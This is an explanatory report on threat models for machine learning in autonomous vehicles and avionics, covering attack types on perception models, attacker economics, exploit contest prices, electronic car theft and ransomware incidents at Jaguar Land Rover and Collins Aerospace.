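# Who would attack avionics or autonomous vehicles, and why: attackers' motives and the defender's threat model

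## Machine learning in cars and aircraft, and how it can be attacked

Automated cars, and a smaller number of aircraft, use machine learning for tasks that lives depend on. Engineers collect many examples, such as street photographs with every pedestrian outlined, instead of writing the software rule by rule. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the software's internal numbers (its weights) until its answers fit the examples. The resulting model usually does well on scenes like those in the examples, but it can fail badly on a scene that somebody has arranged to confuse it. Over about a decade, researchers have arranged scenes that made models overlook stop signs, detect cars in empty lanes and misread speed limits.

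Many attacks are possible, and nobody can defend against every one that has worked in a laboratory. Manufacturers, operators and regulators therefore need to know who would attack. They usually use a threat model, which states who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Writing one requires knowing where the system uses machine learning and how those parts can be attacked.

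### Where cars use learned models

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on vehicle vision and describes the software as a series of steps. Cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Software filters and synchronises the recordings and often merges them. Learned models, with some hand-written rules, then turn the result into a list of objects, lanes and signs. This stage is called perception. Next, prediction software estimates where each pedestrian and car will be in a few seconds, and planning software chooses a path and a speed. Developers increasingly use learned models for prediction and planning too, and some train a single network to turn camera images into steering commands.

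An early error can affect the later stages. If the list of objects lacks a pedestrian, the planner will not brake for that pedestrian. Perception is therefore the natural place to attack, and most of the experiments below concern it.

Cars that still need a human driver often have another learned model, which uses a cabin camera's video of the driver's face to judge whether the driver is watching the road. The driver has the best reason of anyone to fool this model.

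The industry grades automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Many cars on sale have level 2 systems, which keep the car in its lane and hold its speed while the driver stays responsible. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The leading American operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It served 15 American cities that month and had 15 more on its list (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo says its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

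California's regulator publishes more detail. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026 and 33.3 million miles of driving in the third quarter. The Chinese company Baidu runs the other very large service, Apollo Go, which is present in 30 cities but is only testing in some of them, such as London. According to Baidu's quarterly results, as summarised in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres in the quarter and has driven more than 390 million kilometres (some 240 million miles) in total. The two companies' totals are not quite comparable, since Waymo counts only miles with no human driver and Baidu reports autonomous driving in general. These cars are now common enough that an attacker would not have to go looking for one.

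### Where aircraft use them, and where they do not

Most avionics in service (the electronics an aircraft uses to navigate, communicate and fly on autopilot) contain no learned model. One reason is that DO-178C, the usual standard for approving airborne software, requires developers to trace their code to written requirements, and nobody can write a requirement for one weight among millions in a neural network. Regulators are working on an alternative, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, released proposed specifications for trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025.

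Vision-based landing uses a camera to find the runway, so that an aircraft can land without radio guidance from the ground. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from Airbus, Thales and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, uses a three-step design. A learned detector draws a box around the runway, a second step finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a third, which can be ordinary geometry, calculates the aircraft's position from the corners. The paper covers only the first step, and provides about 110,000 synthetic images for training and testing detectors. All the images show good weather and are set between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold. Other groups have used an earlier version of the dataset in work towards certification, but that version covered only airports with a single runway, and airports with two or more handle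 80% of commercial traffic. Bougacha and colleagues also say that the field lacks a standard definition of the task and adequate metrics for it. Without these, a learned detector seems unlikely to be in charge of an airliner's landing any time soon.

Collision avoidance is older, and regulators have long required it on airliners. The system in general use, TCAS, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Its logic is hand-written. A newer family, ACAS X, has had a published standard for airliners since 2018. It looks up its advice in large numerical tables, which engineers compute in advance by optimisation. This differs from machine learning because the tables come from an explicit model of how aircraft move, so there are no training examples for an attacker to corrupt. Researchers have trained neural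 networks to replace the tables in the drone version, mainly to save memory. These networks became a popular test case for software verification, but that does not mean they are approved for flight.

American rules don't require an airworthiness certificate for small commercial drones, so a manufacturer can sell one without the kind of approval that an airliner's software needs, even if it uses a learned vision model to follow a person or dodge a tree. Larger drones and passenger-carrying air taxis face more demanding approval.

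An aircraft with no machine learning on board can still be deceived, because it depends on radio. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about electric air taxis, but it notes that the weaknesses of their onboard avionics often exist in airliners, helicopters and private aircraft too. The aircraft gets its position from satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is the best known). It broadcasts that position to others through ADS-B, in plain text and with no built-in way for a receiver to check who sent it. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, relies on two known radio frequencies. Air traffic controllers give instructions by voice, and the survey lists cloned voices among the threats, so an attacker could use AI to deceive a pilot over an ordinary radio channel.

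### The model, the signals and everything around them

An attacker can target the learned model, the sensors and signals that feed it, or the vehicle or company around it. People often confuse these targets and draw the wrong conclusions from incidents. For example, a report that hundreds of flights lost GPS is useful evidence about radio interference but not about attacks on neural networks. A burnt robotaxi is evidence of anger at robotaxis, but the arsonist did not need to know that the car contained a model.

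In an evasion attack, one of several kinds of attack on the model itself, the attacker doesn't change the model but feeds it misleading inputs, called adversarial examples, while it is in use. If the model *f* gives the right answer for an input *x*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that they can actually make and that makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) wrong. In a digital image, *δ* can be a faint change to every pixel, but on a street it has to be an object, a pattern or a patch of light that keeps working as the car approaches and the angle changes. Researchers deal with this by searching for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. Chen and colleagues did so in an attack called ShapeShifter, which Gupta and Passerone describe. Under physical conditions, a widely used detector consistently identified the altered stop signs as something else.

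A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data used to train the model. Suppose a contractor who labels photographs uses the label "speed limit" for every stop sign that has a small yellow sticker on it. The finished model may read ordinary stop signs correctly, pass its tests, and misread only the stop signs that someone has put a yellow sticker on.

Model theft means copying a model, either by taking its file or by querying it many times and training an imitation on the outputs. For example, an engineer might leave for a competitor with the weights on a memory stick. The theft does not cause any car to malfunction, at least not immediately.

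Gupta and Passerone list eight kinds of attack in all, including membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Several of the eight threaten confidentiality more than safety.

Attacks on sensors and signals do not require a learned model, though they may mislead one. Jamming drowns out a radio signal so the receiver loses it. A strong enough transmitter near an airport can leave an approaching crew with no GPS position. The crew will usually notice because the instruments show the loss. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, and it can be worse because nothing seems to be missing. For example, a false ADS-B broadcast can make a nonexistent aircraft appear on other people's displays.

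Some experimental attacks involve both the sensors and the software that interprets their data. GhostStripe, an attack in Gupta and Passerone's survey, uses flickering light-emitting diodes. A typical camera records an image row by row, so the flicker appears in the picture as stripes, which a person at the roadside does not see, and the stripes make the model misread the sign. Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack works on cars that compare camera and lidar data. The attacker adds false lidar readings that are consistent with what the camera sees, so the comparison does not expose them. The weakness in this case lies in how the software combines the two sources. For mixed cases like these, it is useful to ask which part a defender would have to repair.

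The broadest target is the vehicle or company around the model, including the car's locks and wheels, the depot, the staff, the customer accounts and the servers. In aviation, it also includes the tablet pilots use for charts and take-off performance calculations, which Ghazanfari and colleagues list as a possible way in for malware. Robotaxi companies also have large human operations. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per thousand miles. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the service might achieve more by targeting those staff, or the link to them, than by targeting the vision model.

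### What the attacker knows

Security researchers distinguish attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights, and can calculate which change to each pixel would push the answer further from the truth. This is the easiest setting for the attacker, and it is convenient for researchers because they can download a public model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In the strictest version, the model returns only its decision, without a score to show whether an attempt came close.

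Attacks are harder with less knowledge of the target model, but still possible. Gupta and Passerone cite work by Liu and Hu, who saw only the models' final decisions and still designed an object that, placed naturally in a scene, misled seven models that recognise three-dimensional shapes. Attackers can also develop an attack on their own model and hope it works on the target, as it sometimes does. AdvRoad, a printed poster that looks like part of the road surface and makes camera-based detectors report an obstacle, worked across different detectors and in physical tests. Stealing a model also helps, because a good copy gives the thief something close to white-box knowledge of the original.

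A stranger at the kerb has even less information than Liu and Hu had. The stranger can see a car slow down but not the model's decision, so they cannot tell whether the car reacted to the doctored sign, a cyclist or an entry in its map. Nor can they easily repeat the test a few thousand times. Someone who buys a car with driver assistance can learn more, since they can drive it past the same sign all week or take the computer out and study it. An engineer at the manufacturer may have full access to the model. A success rate from a white-box experiment therefore applies, at best, to insiders and people who have already stolen the model, unless the researchers also showed that the attack works without such access.

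### Motive, capability and opportunity

An attacker's capability includes knowledge, skill, equipment and access. A threat model also needs to cover motive and opportunity. Motive is what the attacker expects to gain, whether money, power, attention, revenge, convenience or simply pleasure. Opportunity is a time and place where the attacker can reach the target at a risk they will accept.

Attackers can get close to a car much more easily than to an aircraft in flight. Anyone can walk up to a robotaxi at a red light, and there is often no passenger to object. By Hubbard's figures, 47.9% of the miles that Waymo drove in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard. Cameras also deter attackers, however. Nobody can put a sticker in front of an airliner at cruising height, but a radio transmitter can reach it from a long way off.

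The research literature is mostly about what attackers can do. Gupta and Passerone compare their eight kinds of attack by mechanism, the part of the system affected, the capabilities the adversary needs, and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. These criteria are sensible for an engineer, but they leave out what the attacker would gain.

In one experiment from the survey, Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect a patch of sunlight onto a 30 km/h speed limit sign, and the model read it as 80. This is rather alarming, since a mirror costs next to nothing and the trick takes no knowledge of the car. But the attacker would have to stand near the sign with the mirror on a sunny day and wait for a car that takes its speed limit from the camera alone. If everything worked, a stranger's car might go too fast for a while. The attacker would make no money, could not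 be sure of hurting a particular passenger, and would get attention only by explaining afterwards what had happened. The researchers' motive was to find the weakness and publish it. Their success is good evidence that the weakness exists, but not that anyone else wants to use it.

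## Estimating what an attack is worth to the attacker

A defender can roughly estimate whether an attack like the mirror trick would be worth anyone's trouble. Let *p* be the chance that the attack succeeds and *G* the attacker's gain if it does. Let *C* be the cost of preparing and carrying out the attack, *q* the chance that somebody catches the attacker, and *L* the loss that the attacker then suffers. On average, the attack is worth

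*p*·*G* − *C* − *q*·*L*

to the attacker. It pays if this figure is positive and also beats whatever else the attacker could do with the same time and money. There is nearly always something else. Someone who wants a crash at a junction could simply take the stop sign away, and someone who can fool a neural network could probably get a well-paid job.

The approach comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources in another way. Criminals, on this view, need not have unusual motives, because their costs and benefits may simply differ from other people's. With the letters above, Becker's expression for the expected utility of an offence is

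*q*·*U*(*Y* − *L*) + (1 − *q*)·*U*(*Y*),

where *Y* is the income from the offence and the function *U* converts income into satisfaction. (Becker's own *p* is the chance of conviction, which is *q* here.) If the offender cares only about the average result, *U* is a straight line and the expression reduces to *Y* − *q*·*L*. Replacing *Y* with *p*·*G* − *C*, to allow for attacks that fail, gives the formula above.

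*L* depends on the person as well as the law. Becker counts a prison sentence as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value the prisoner puts on lost freedom and consumption. A well-paid engineer therefore loses more from a year in prison than somebody without a job.

### An extortionist and a car thief

The figures in this example are invented. An extortionist tampers with a road sign so that robotaxis misread it, then demands $50,000 from the operator. The attack costs $5,000, and there is a 2% chance that the operator pays. The attack is worth 0.02 × $50,000 − $5,000 = −$4,000, before any penalty.

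A car thief has a 50% chance of driving off with a car that sells for $10,000. Tools and time cost $500, and the thief runs a 5% risk of an arrest that would cost $50,000. The attempt has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − $500 − 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,000.

The table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others alone. It still ignores the extortionist's penalty.

| | Extortion: assumed | Breaks even at | Matches the theft at | Theft: assumed | Stops paying at |
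|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gain, *G* | $50,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost, *C* | $5,000 | $1,000 | never | $500 | $2,500 |
| Chance of arrest, *q* | – | – | – | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Penalty, *L* | – | – | – | $50,000 | $90,000 |

The extortionist would prefer signs to cars only if the operator were seven times as likely to pay, or paid seven times as much. Lower costs would not be enough, because even a free attack on the sign would bring in only $1,000 on average, less than the theft would.

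The comparison also favors the extortionist by understating the risk of being caught. Contacting the company and collecting the money both give the police leads. If the extortionist faced the same expected penalty as the thief ($2,500), extortion would need a 19% chance of payment to be as attractive as theft.

Doubling the thief's chance of arrest would turn the $2,000 profit into a $500 loss. The thief would then do better not to steal, but theft would still lose less than the sign. Theft would become the worse choice of the two only if the chance of arrest rose above 17%.

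Nobody knows *p* or *q* precisely, but the sign attack stays unattractive over a wide range of estimates, which is often all a defender needs to know.

### Why attackers rarely tailor an attack to one victim

The example treats each attack as a single event, but many criminals make their money by repeating the same attack. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims, from attacks that take some work for each victim. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800, which would pay for an hour's work at the minimum wage on each of 386 targets.

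In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic fraudulent email and 72% for one tailored to them, so tailoring improved the odds 4.5-fold. But the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people. If tailoring improved the odds by no more than that, each victim would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much for the tailored attack to earn the same $2,800.

The targeted attacker therefore needs a few victims who are worth far more than the rest, and a way to identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough for such victims to exist (fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average), but that also makes almost everyone else not worth the attacker's time.

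Florêncio and Herley used similar reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm, although many of them ignore basic precautions. A system may be only as strong as its weakest link when one determined attacker targets one victim, but an attacker who targets everybody has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield, so nobody does it, and most of these weak passwords are never exploited.

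Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, adds the cost of finding the right victims. If one target in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, the attacker has to find a visible feature that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the others. Attacks that require being near the victim are especially hard to scale, since getting close to a million people costs much more than getting close to one.

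The sign attack has both problems. To make money from private cars, the attacker would need one that takes its speed limit from the camera, has no map showing a different limit, and belongs to somebody who would pay. The attacker can't tell from the roadside which cars meet these conditions.

The attacker then has to collect the money. Herley points out that stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the account balances, because banks can reverse most transfers and few people are willing to pass the money on. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made only $2.7 million from it.

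These figures are old, and criminals have since become better at making single companies pay. Herley also limits the argument to attackers who want money. A person with a grudge against one passenger does not need a second victim. Still, the argument explains why so many weaknesses that can be exploited in the laboratory never appear in crime reports, even when nobody has fixed them.

### When a fleet runs the same software

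A robotaxi fleet seems to undermine this argument. If thousands of cars run the same model, a pattern that fools one may fool them all, and the attacker has to develop it only once.

An attack costs *F* to develop and *c* each time it is used, so *n* uses cost *F* + *n*·*c*. Suppose that $4,500 of the extortionist's $5,000 went on development. Each sign then costs a further $500 and brings in $1,000 on average, so the attacker recovers the development cost after nine signs. This again ignores the penalty. A 1% chance of losing $50,000 at each sign would cancel the $500 profit per sign. The calculation also assumes that the operator does nothing after the first eight demands.

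Identical software spreads *F* over many cars but doesn't change *c*. The attack scales only if the attacker can also deliver it to many cars with little effort per car. Stickers don't scale, because somebody has to travel to every junction. A malicious command sent over the operator's network would scale, and so would poisoned training data, since the company itself would install the resulting model in every car. A doctored sign at a busy junction is somewhere in between, because hundreds of robotaxis might pass it each day, but the operator could send them down another street.

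A fleet also lets an attacker demand payment from one company instead of making small demands of thousands of private owners. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars have a single operator, which provides the concentrated, visible value that Herley's targeted attacker needs. An attack tailored to one company could be worthwhile even if the attacker never used it again, provided that it threatened the whole service, which tampering with one sign does not.

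The defender benefits from uniformity too, because the operator can compare reports from all its cars and repair them with one update. *Small World*, a paper on attackers who pursue the same pool of victims, shows that rival attackers together always extract less than one attacker would alone. With a fleet, they could extract far less, because the repair that follows the first demand might leave nothing for the others.

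### What exploit prices reveal about cost

Outsiders can seldom observe *C*, but some buyers publish what they will pay for a working attack. Pwn2Own Automotive is an annual contest in which researchers break into car equipment on stage, using flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. For the January 2026 contest in Tokyo, the organiser, Zero Day Initiative, offered $20,000 for taking over an aftermarket entertainment unit and $35,000 for taking over a Tesla's entertainment unit through its USB port. It offered $200,000 for attacking Tesla's driver-assistance computer, Autopilot, from the car's internal network, $400,000 for attacking it entirely from a distance, and $500,000 for gaining full control of it from a distance.

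If teams often win a contest's prize for an attack, the prize is a rough upper limit on what the attack costs a skilled team. Researchers would probably stop entering if the work regularly cost them more than they could win, although some also want the publicity.

A prize that nobody wins is harder to interpret. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the overall winners finished with 28 points. The fully remote Autopilot attack alone was worth 40, so nobody can have completed it. Perhaps it costs more than $400,000 to develop, or someone who has it can sell it for more elsewhere.

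The organisers offered more than $3 million in prizes in 2026 (SecurityWeek, *Over $3 Million in Prizes Offered at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*) but paid $1,047,000 for 76 flaws, or about $13,800 each (Childs). The average was about $27,000 in 2024, when the contest paid $1,323,750 for 49 flaws (Childs, 2024, *Announcing Pwn2Own Automotive for 2025*), and about $18,000 in 2025, when it paid $886,250 for 49 flaws (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results*). The fall may partly reflect a different mix of targets. The full prize also goes only to the first team to break a device. On the last day in 2026, two teams received $5,000 each for new flaws in an Alpine entertainment unit with a listed prize of $20,000.

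These prices can be far higher than a criminal's costs. *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2026* (Bieri, 2026) describes how a team from Compass Security attacked the same Alpine unit. Alpine had not fixed any of the code-execution flaws from earlier contests, so the team's exploit from the previous year got them in very quickly. A criminal could use those old flaws for almost nothing, but the contest rules barred them, so the team had to find another to compete for the prize.

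Prices also leave out most of what happens after the break-in, such as reaching a real victim, staying hidden and getting paid. The technical part can fail too, as it did for Bieri's team on stage in 2025. The contest's network address was longer than the one they had practised with, which made their code one byte too long.

This contest offers no prize for attacks on perception. An entry has to run the attacker's code on the target or extract secret data from it, so a poster that makes a car brake would not qualify. The rules also exclude relay attacks, which extend the signal of a car key to open the car, even though these are more useful to a thief than control of Autopilot. The Autopilot prizes might indicate what it costs to copy a model by hacking into the computer that runs it, but someone who owns the car has easier access to that computer.

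### Gains that are not money, bad guesses and absent courts

Becker counted income as "monetary plus psychic", so the formula can include revenge, attention or fun. But an analyst can then use it to explain any attack after the fact. If a teenager spends a weekend confusing robotaxis, for example, the analyst can always say that the fun must have been worth more to the teenager than the time it took.

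A defender can more usefully run the calculation backwards and ask who would value success enough to attempt the attack. At a cost of $5,000 and a 2% chance of success, the sign attack makes sense only to someone who values success at $250,000 or more. A bored passer-by is unlikely to value it that highly, but someone who wants to discredit the whole industry conceivably could. An owner who tampers with a car to avoid a fee is easier to assess, because the fee has a market price.

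Attackers also act on beliefs that may be wrong. An extortionist who thinks the chance of payment is 20% expects a profit of $5,000 before penalties, so they attack. They will probably lose money and give up, but the defender still has to deal with the sign. Unprofitable attacks are likely to be sporadic, though a steady supply of overoptimistic attackers could keep them going.

Attitudes to risk also affect what an attack is worth to an attacker. Most people prefer a certain £10 to an even chance of £20, but prefer an even chance of losing £20 to a certain loss of £10, according to a University of Cambridge lecture (2025). An attacker who is already in debt may therefore take a bet with a poor average return. This evidence is about people in general, and evidence about attackers is scarcer. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market because nobody had measured the factors behind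 attackers' economic decisions.

In the simple formula, doubling the chance of arrest deters exactly as much as doubling the penalty. But in older estimates that Becker cites for seven American felonies, the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. In his model, this means that offenders like risk. These estimates give a robotaxi operator a reason to expect cameras that identify vandals to deter more than a campaign for longer sentences.

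For a state, *L* is unlikely to include prison, but it does include the harm other governments can do by retaliating, imposing sanctions or exposing a method the state hoped to use again. *q* is the chance that those governments can show who carried out the attack. The cost of an exploit hardly matters to a defence ministry, so its decision depends mostly on how the attack compares with its other options. A state may also decide that a flaw is worth more unused, because using it once could lead the manufacturer to repair it.

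### How AI tools change the calculation

AI tools are now lowering *C*, at least for attacks on software. *Failure got cheap* (Vauda) describes a model that Carlini and colleagues published in May 2025, in which the value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. If that cost is $50,000 and the attacker makes $100 per victim (invented figures again), the attacker needs 500 victims to break even. If the cost falls to $500, the attacker needs only five, so programs with few users, which attackers used to ignore, become worth attacking.

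The best evidence from 2026 comes from another Pwn2Own contest, held in Berlin in May, which was not about cars. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 450% and attributes the rise to AI. For the first time in 19 years, the organisers turned away researchers who had working exploits. They then capped the October contest at 80 entries, with at most ten places for people without an established record of earnings from the programme, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). That announcement attributes the limits to the large number of registrations but does not explain why there were so many.

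So many more people probably could not have had working exploits unless exploits had become much cheaper, although a count of submissions does not measure cost directly. The car contest in January fits the same pattern, since entrants showed more flaws and received less money for each.

Cheaper code helps some attackers much more than others. If AI tools cut the extortionist's development cost from $4,500 to $450, the first sign attack would make $50 before penalties. Somebody would still have to go to the sign, and the operator would be no more likely to pay. For a remote attack on a charging station or a car's internet connection, development may be nearly the whole cost, so the same tools could make an unprofitable attack profitable. The risk probably rises most for obscure equipment and small fleets, because their obscurity used to protect them. AI can also do some of the per-victim work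 that made attacks expensive for Herley's targeted attacker, such as writing a convincing personal message to each employee at a depot.

Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws, but the Alpine unit shows that finding a flaw doesn't get it fixed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) is more encouraging. It calculates that with five attackers and ten independent defences, the chance of any breach is only one in a thousand, even if each defence fails 43% of the time. Keeping the risk that low against a hundred times as many attackers would require only six more defences. This holds only if the defences fail independently, and two safeguards that rely on the same camera or the same model may well fail together.

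## Assessing criminals: theft, extortion and fraud

Of all attackers, criminals who want money fit the expected-gain formula best, because their gain can be measured in currency. A defender can ask what the criminal sells or demands, who pays, and whether deceiving a learned model would earn more than the methods criminals already use.

### Electronic car theft

A modern car unlocks and starts when it receives the right radio signal from its key, and thieves use devices that imitate the key or program a new one. Victoria Police, in Australia, estimate that thieves take more than 10,000 vehicles a year this way (*800 key cloning devices seized as police confront escalating car theft*, 2026). Victoria recorded 33,212 vehicle thefts in the year to September 2025, so electronic thefts make up about 30%.

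The estimate is an inference, typically from cases where the car is gone, the owner still has the keys and there was no burglary or robbery. Thieves may have towed some of those cars, but towing can hardly explain the trend. Thefts of Toyota Land Cruisers that looked electronic rose from 89 in 2022 to 846 in 2025, and thefts of Subaru Imprezas rose from 31 to 445.

Vehicle theft in the UK has risen by 75% in a decade, Glantz, Williams and Greig report in *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK*, a study for the security think tank RUSI. *Car Theft Statistics in the UK*, from a commercial website, gives more than 133,000 police-recorded thefts for 2024 and cites RUSI's estimate that vehicle theft costs the country at least £1.77 billion a year. It is harder to say how many of these thefts were electronic. The crime survey for England and Wales records whether a thief manipulated the signal from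 a remote lock, but the national statistics office, the ONS, says the samples are too small for reliable estimates by type of vehicle.

Stolen cars are sold whole or in parts, and some go abroad. *Keyless cars twice as likely to be stolen as non-keyless models* cites research by the insurer Direct Line, now several years old, that put the share of the person who takes the car from the street at about 1.25% of its value, or £500 for a £40,000 car. The rest presumably goes to the people who store, disguise, ship and sell the car.

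£500 is not much for a serious crime, but the risk of conviction per car is low. Cohen, writing for *British Progress*, reports that only 2.12% of British vehicle thefts led to a conviction. At that rate, a theft is worthwhile if the thief considers a conviction no worse than losing about £23,600 (£500 ÷ 0.0212), ignoring costs and failed attempts. However, somebody who stole fifty cars a year would earn £25,000 and, if each theft carried the same independent risk, would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one conviction.

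The equipment is only a minor obstacle. Which?, the British consumer organisation, quotes an insurer as saying that thieves can easily buy the devices online, and Victoria Police seized 800 of them in 2025. Even a high price would matter little, because a thief can reuse the device. If one cost £5,000 (an invented figure) and a thief used it for fifty thefts, it would add £100 to the cost of each.

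British law has mainly punished the use of keyless theft devices. Auto Express describes planned rules under which people found with one would have to prove that they had a legitimate purpose. This would let police arrest a thief before the theft, which is probably easier than tracing a car that has already reached a container port.

None of these thieves would gain anything from altering a road sign, because a car's lock does not use its perception system. A thief could perhaps trick an automated car into stopping, but has little reason to when there are so many parked cars to steal. Robotaxis are also poor targets for theft, since the operator knows where each one is. Glantz and colleagues describe manufacturers as caught in an expensive arms race with thieves, and even flawless perception would not help a manufacturer in it.

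### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

An extortionist demands money to end or prevent a harm. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files, demand payment for the key, and often threaten to publish stolen data.

The costliest cyberattack in British history, against the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, at first looked like ordinary ransomware. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that hackers already inside the company's network struck on 31 August 2025. They warned the company not to involve the British authorities and said they would be in touch in 72 hours. The company called in investigators anyway. Within hours, it had to shut down its own systems to keep the attackers from taking over the whole network. The shutdown stopped factories in England, Brazil, China, India and Slovakia, and production returned to normal only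 in mid-November.

Jaguar Land Rover usually built 5,000 vehicles a week, according to The Star's *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover* (2026), so a five-week stoppage delayed or cancelled about 25,000. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. The attack affected more than 5,000 British organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* (2025).

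It is less clear how much of this the company itself lost. Analysts expected the carmaker to bear more than half of the total, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*. That would be over £950 million, but the New York Times puts the company's cost at about $350 million for the 2026 financial year. The difference may come from how lost sales were counted.

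The attackers apparently earned nothing, because they never demanded money. A loose group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed the attack, and the press speculated that it was responsible. In June 2026 the New York Times, citing five people familiar with the investigation, attributed the attack instead to a group of Russian hackers. Investigators had not determined whether these hackers worked for the Russian government, had its tacit approval or acted independently, according to The Next Web's *Russian hackers were behind the Jaguar Land Rover attack* (2026). The Next Web describes a break-in by callers who tricked employees into handing over their passwords, whereas the New York Times describes one that relied on flaws in ageing technology.

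Leiserson (2026), in *What's in a Norm?*, considers the Russian attribution very likely, though neither the company nor the British government has confirmed it. He argues that a group that wanted money would have used the publicity to press the company to pay. However, the attackers' promise to be in touch in 72 hours is what one would expect from an extortionist. They may have planned a demand and given up once investigators arrived, or imitated a ransom attack as cover.

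Jaguar Land Rover (2026) later told employees that the intruder had accessed some personal data, possibly including passport numbers, but that the company had no evidence that anyone had published or misused it. Extortionists often publish data when a victim refuses to pay, so the apparent lack of publication fits sabotage slightly better than extortion. The attack is good evidence that a break-in can halt a carmaker's operations, but because its motive is unclear, it shows little about what criminals want from carmakers.

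### Collins Aerospace and the airports

The attack on Collins Aerospace, less than three weeks later, is a clearer case of ransomware. Collins, part of the American aerospace and defence company RTX, makes avionics, but the attackers hit MUSE, a system that lets airlines share check-in desks, gates and baggage handling. MUSE runs on the airports' networks rather than RTX's.

RTX's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, says that airports and airlines switched to backup or manual processes and that some flights were late or cancelled. DW reported that Brussels Airport cancelled half of its flights that Sunday. RTX nevertheless expected no material effect on its finances. Passengers, airlines and airports suffered most. A company pays an extortionist to end its own losses, so harm to others helps the extortionist only if those harmed can put pressure on the company.

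Nobody has publicly established who did it. The National Crime Agency (2025) arrested a man in his forties in southern England four days after the attack and released him on bail. According to SC Media, a security researcher identified the ransomware as HardBit, a known strain. teiss' *Ransomware Group Everest Takes Credit for Collins Aerospace Breach* reports that a ransomware group called Everest then claimed responsibility and said it would publish stolen data. The Jaguar Land Rover case is a reason to give such claims little weight.

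More recent attacks on airports have also involved business data. In August 2026 the company that owns Manchester, Stansted and East Midlands airports disclosed a breach affecting 8.7 million customers. It refused to pay a ransom, according to Corry's *English airports cyber attack exposes data of 8.7m customers* (2026). The data included phone numbers and vehicle registrations but no bank details. In November Gatwick disabled its drop-off charge system after somebody gained unauthorised access, which may have exposed customer and payment information, according to International Business Times UK's *Gatwick Airport Says Its Investigation Continues Into Data Breach Affecting Customer Information* (2026). An aircraft could have landed at any of these airports with no effect on its avionics.

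### Why extortionists choose business systems

Attacks on business systems can be very profitable. Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers, often calls a company's IT help desk, pretends to be an employee and asks for access. *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) reports an FBI warning that the group had started targeting retailers and airlines. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) describes an American indictment that alleges 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025 and at least $115 million in ransom payments. Some victims probably paid a lot and others nothing, but the average is about $960,000 per intrusion, compared with $1,000 per road sign for the invented extortionist in the previous section.

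A criminal who can deceive one help desk can try the same story on an airline, a supermarket and a hospital, because hardly any of the skill is specific to transport. A criminal who developed an attack on a particular car's perception would have to recover the development costs from the few companies that use the same model.

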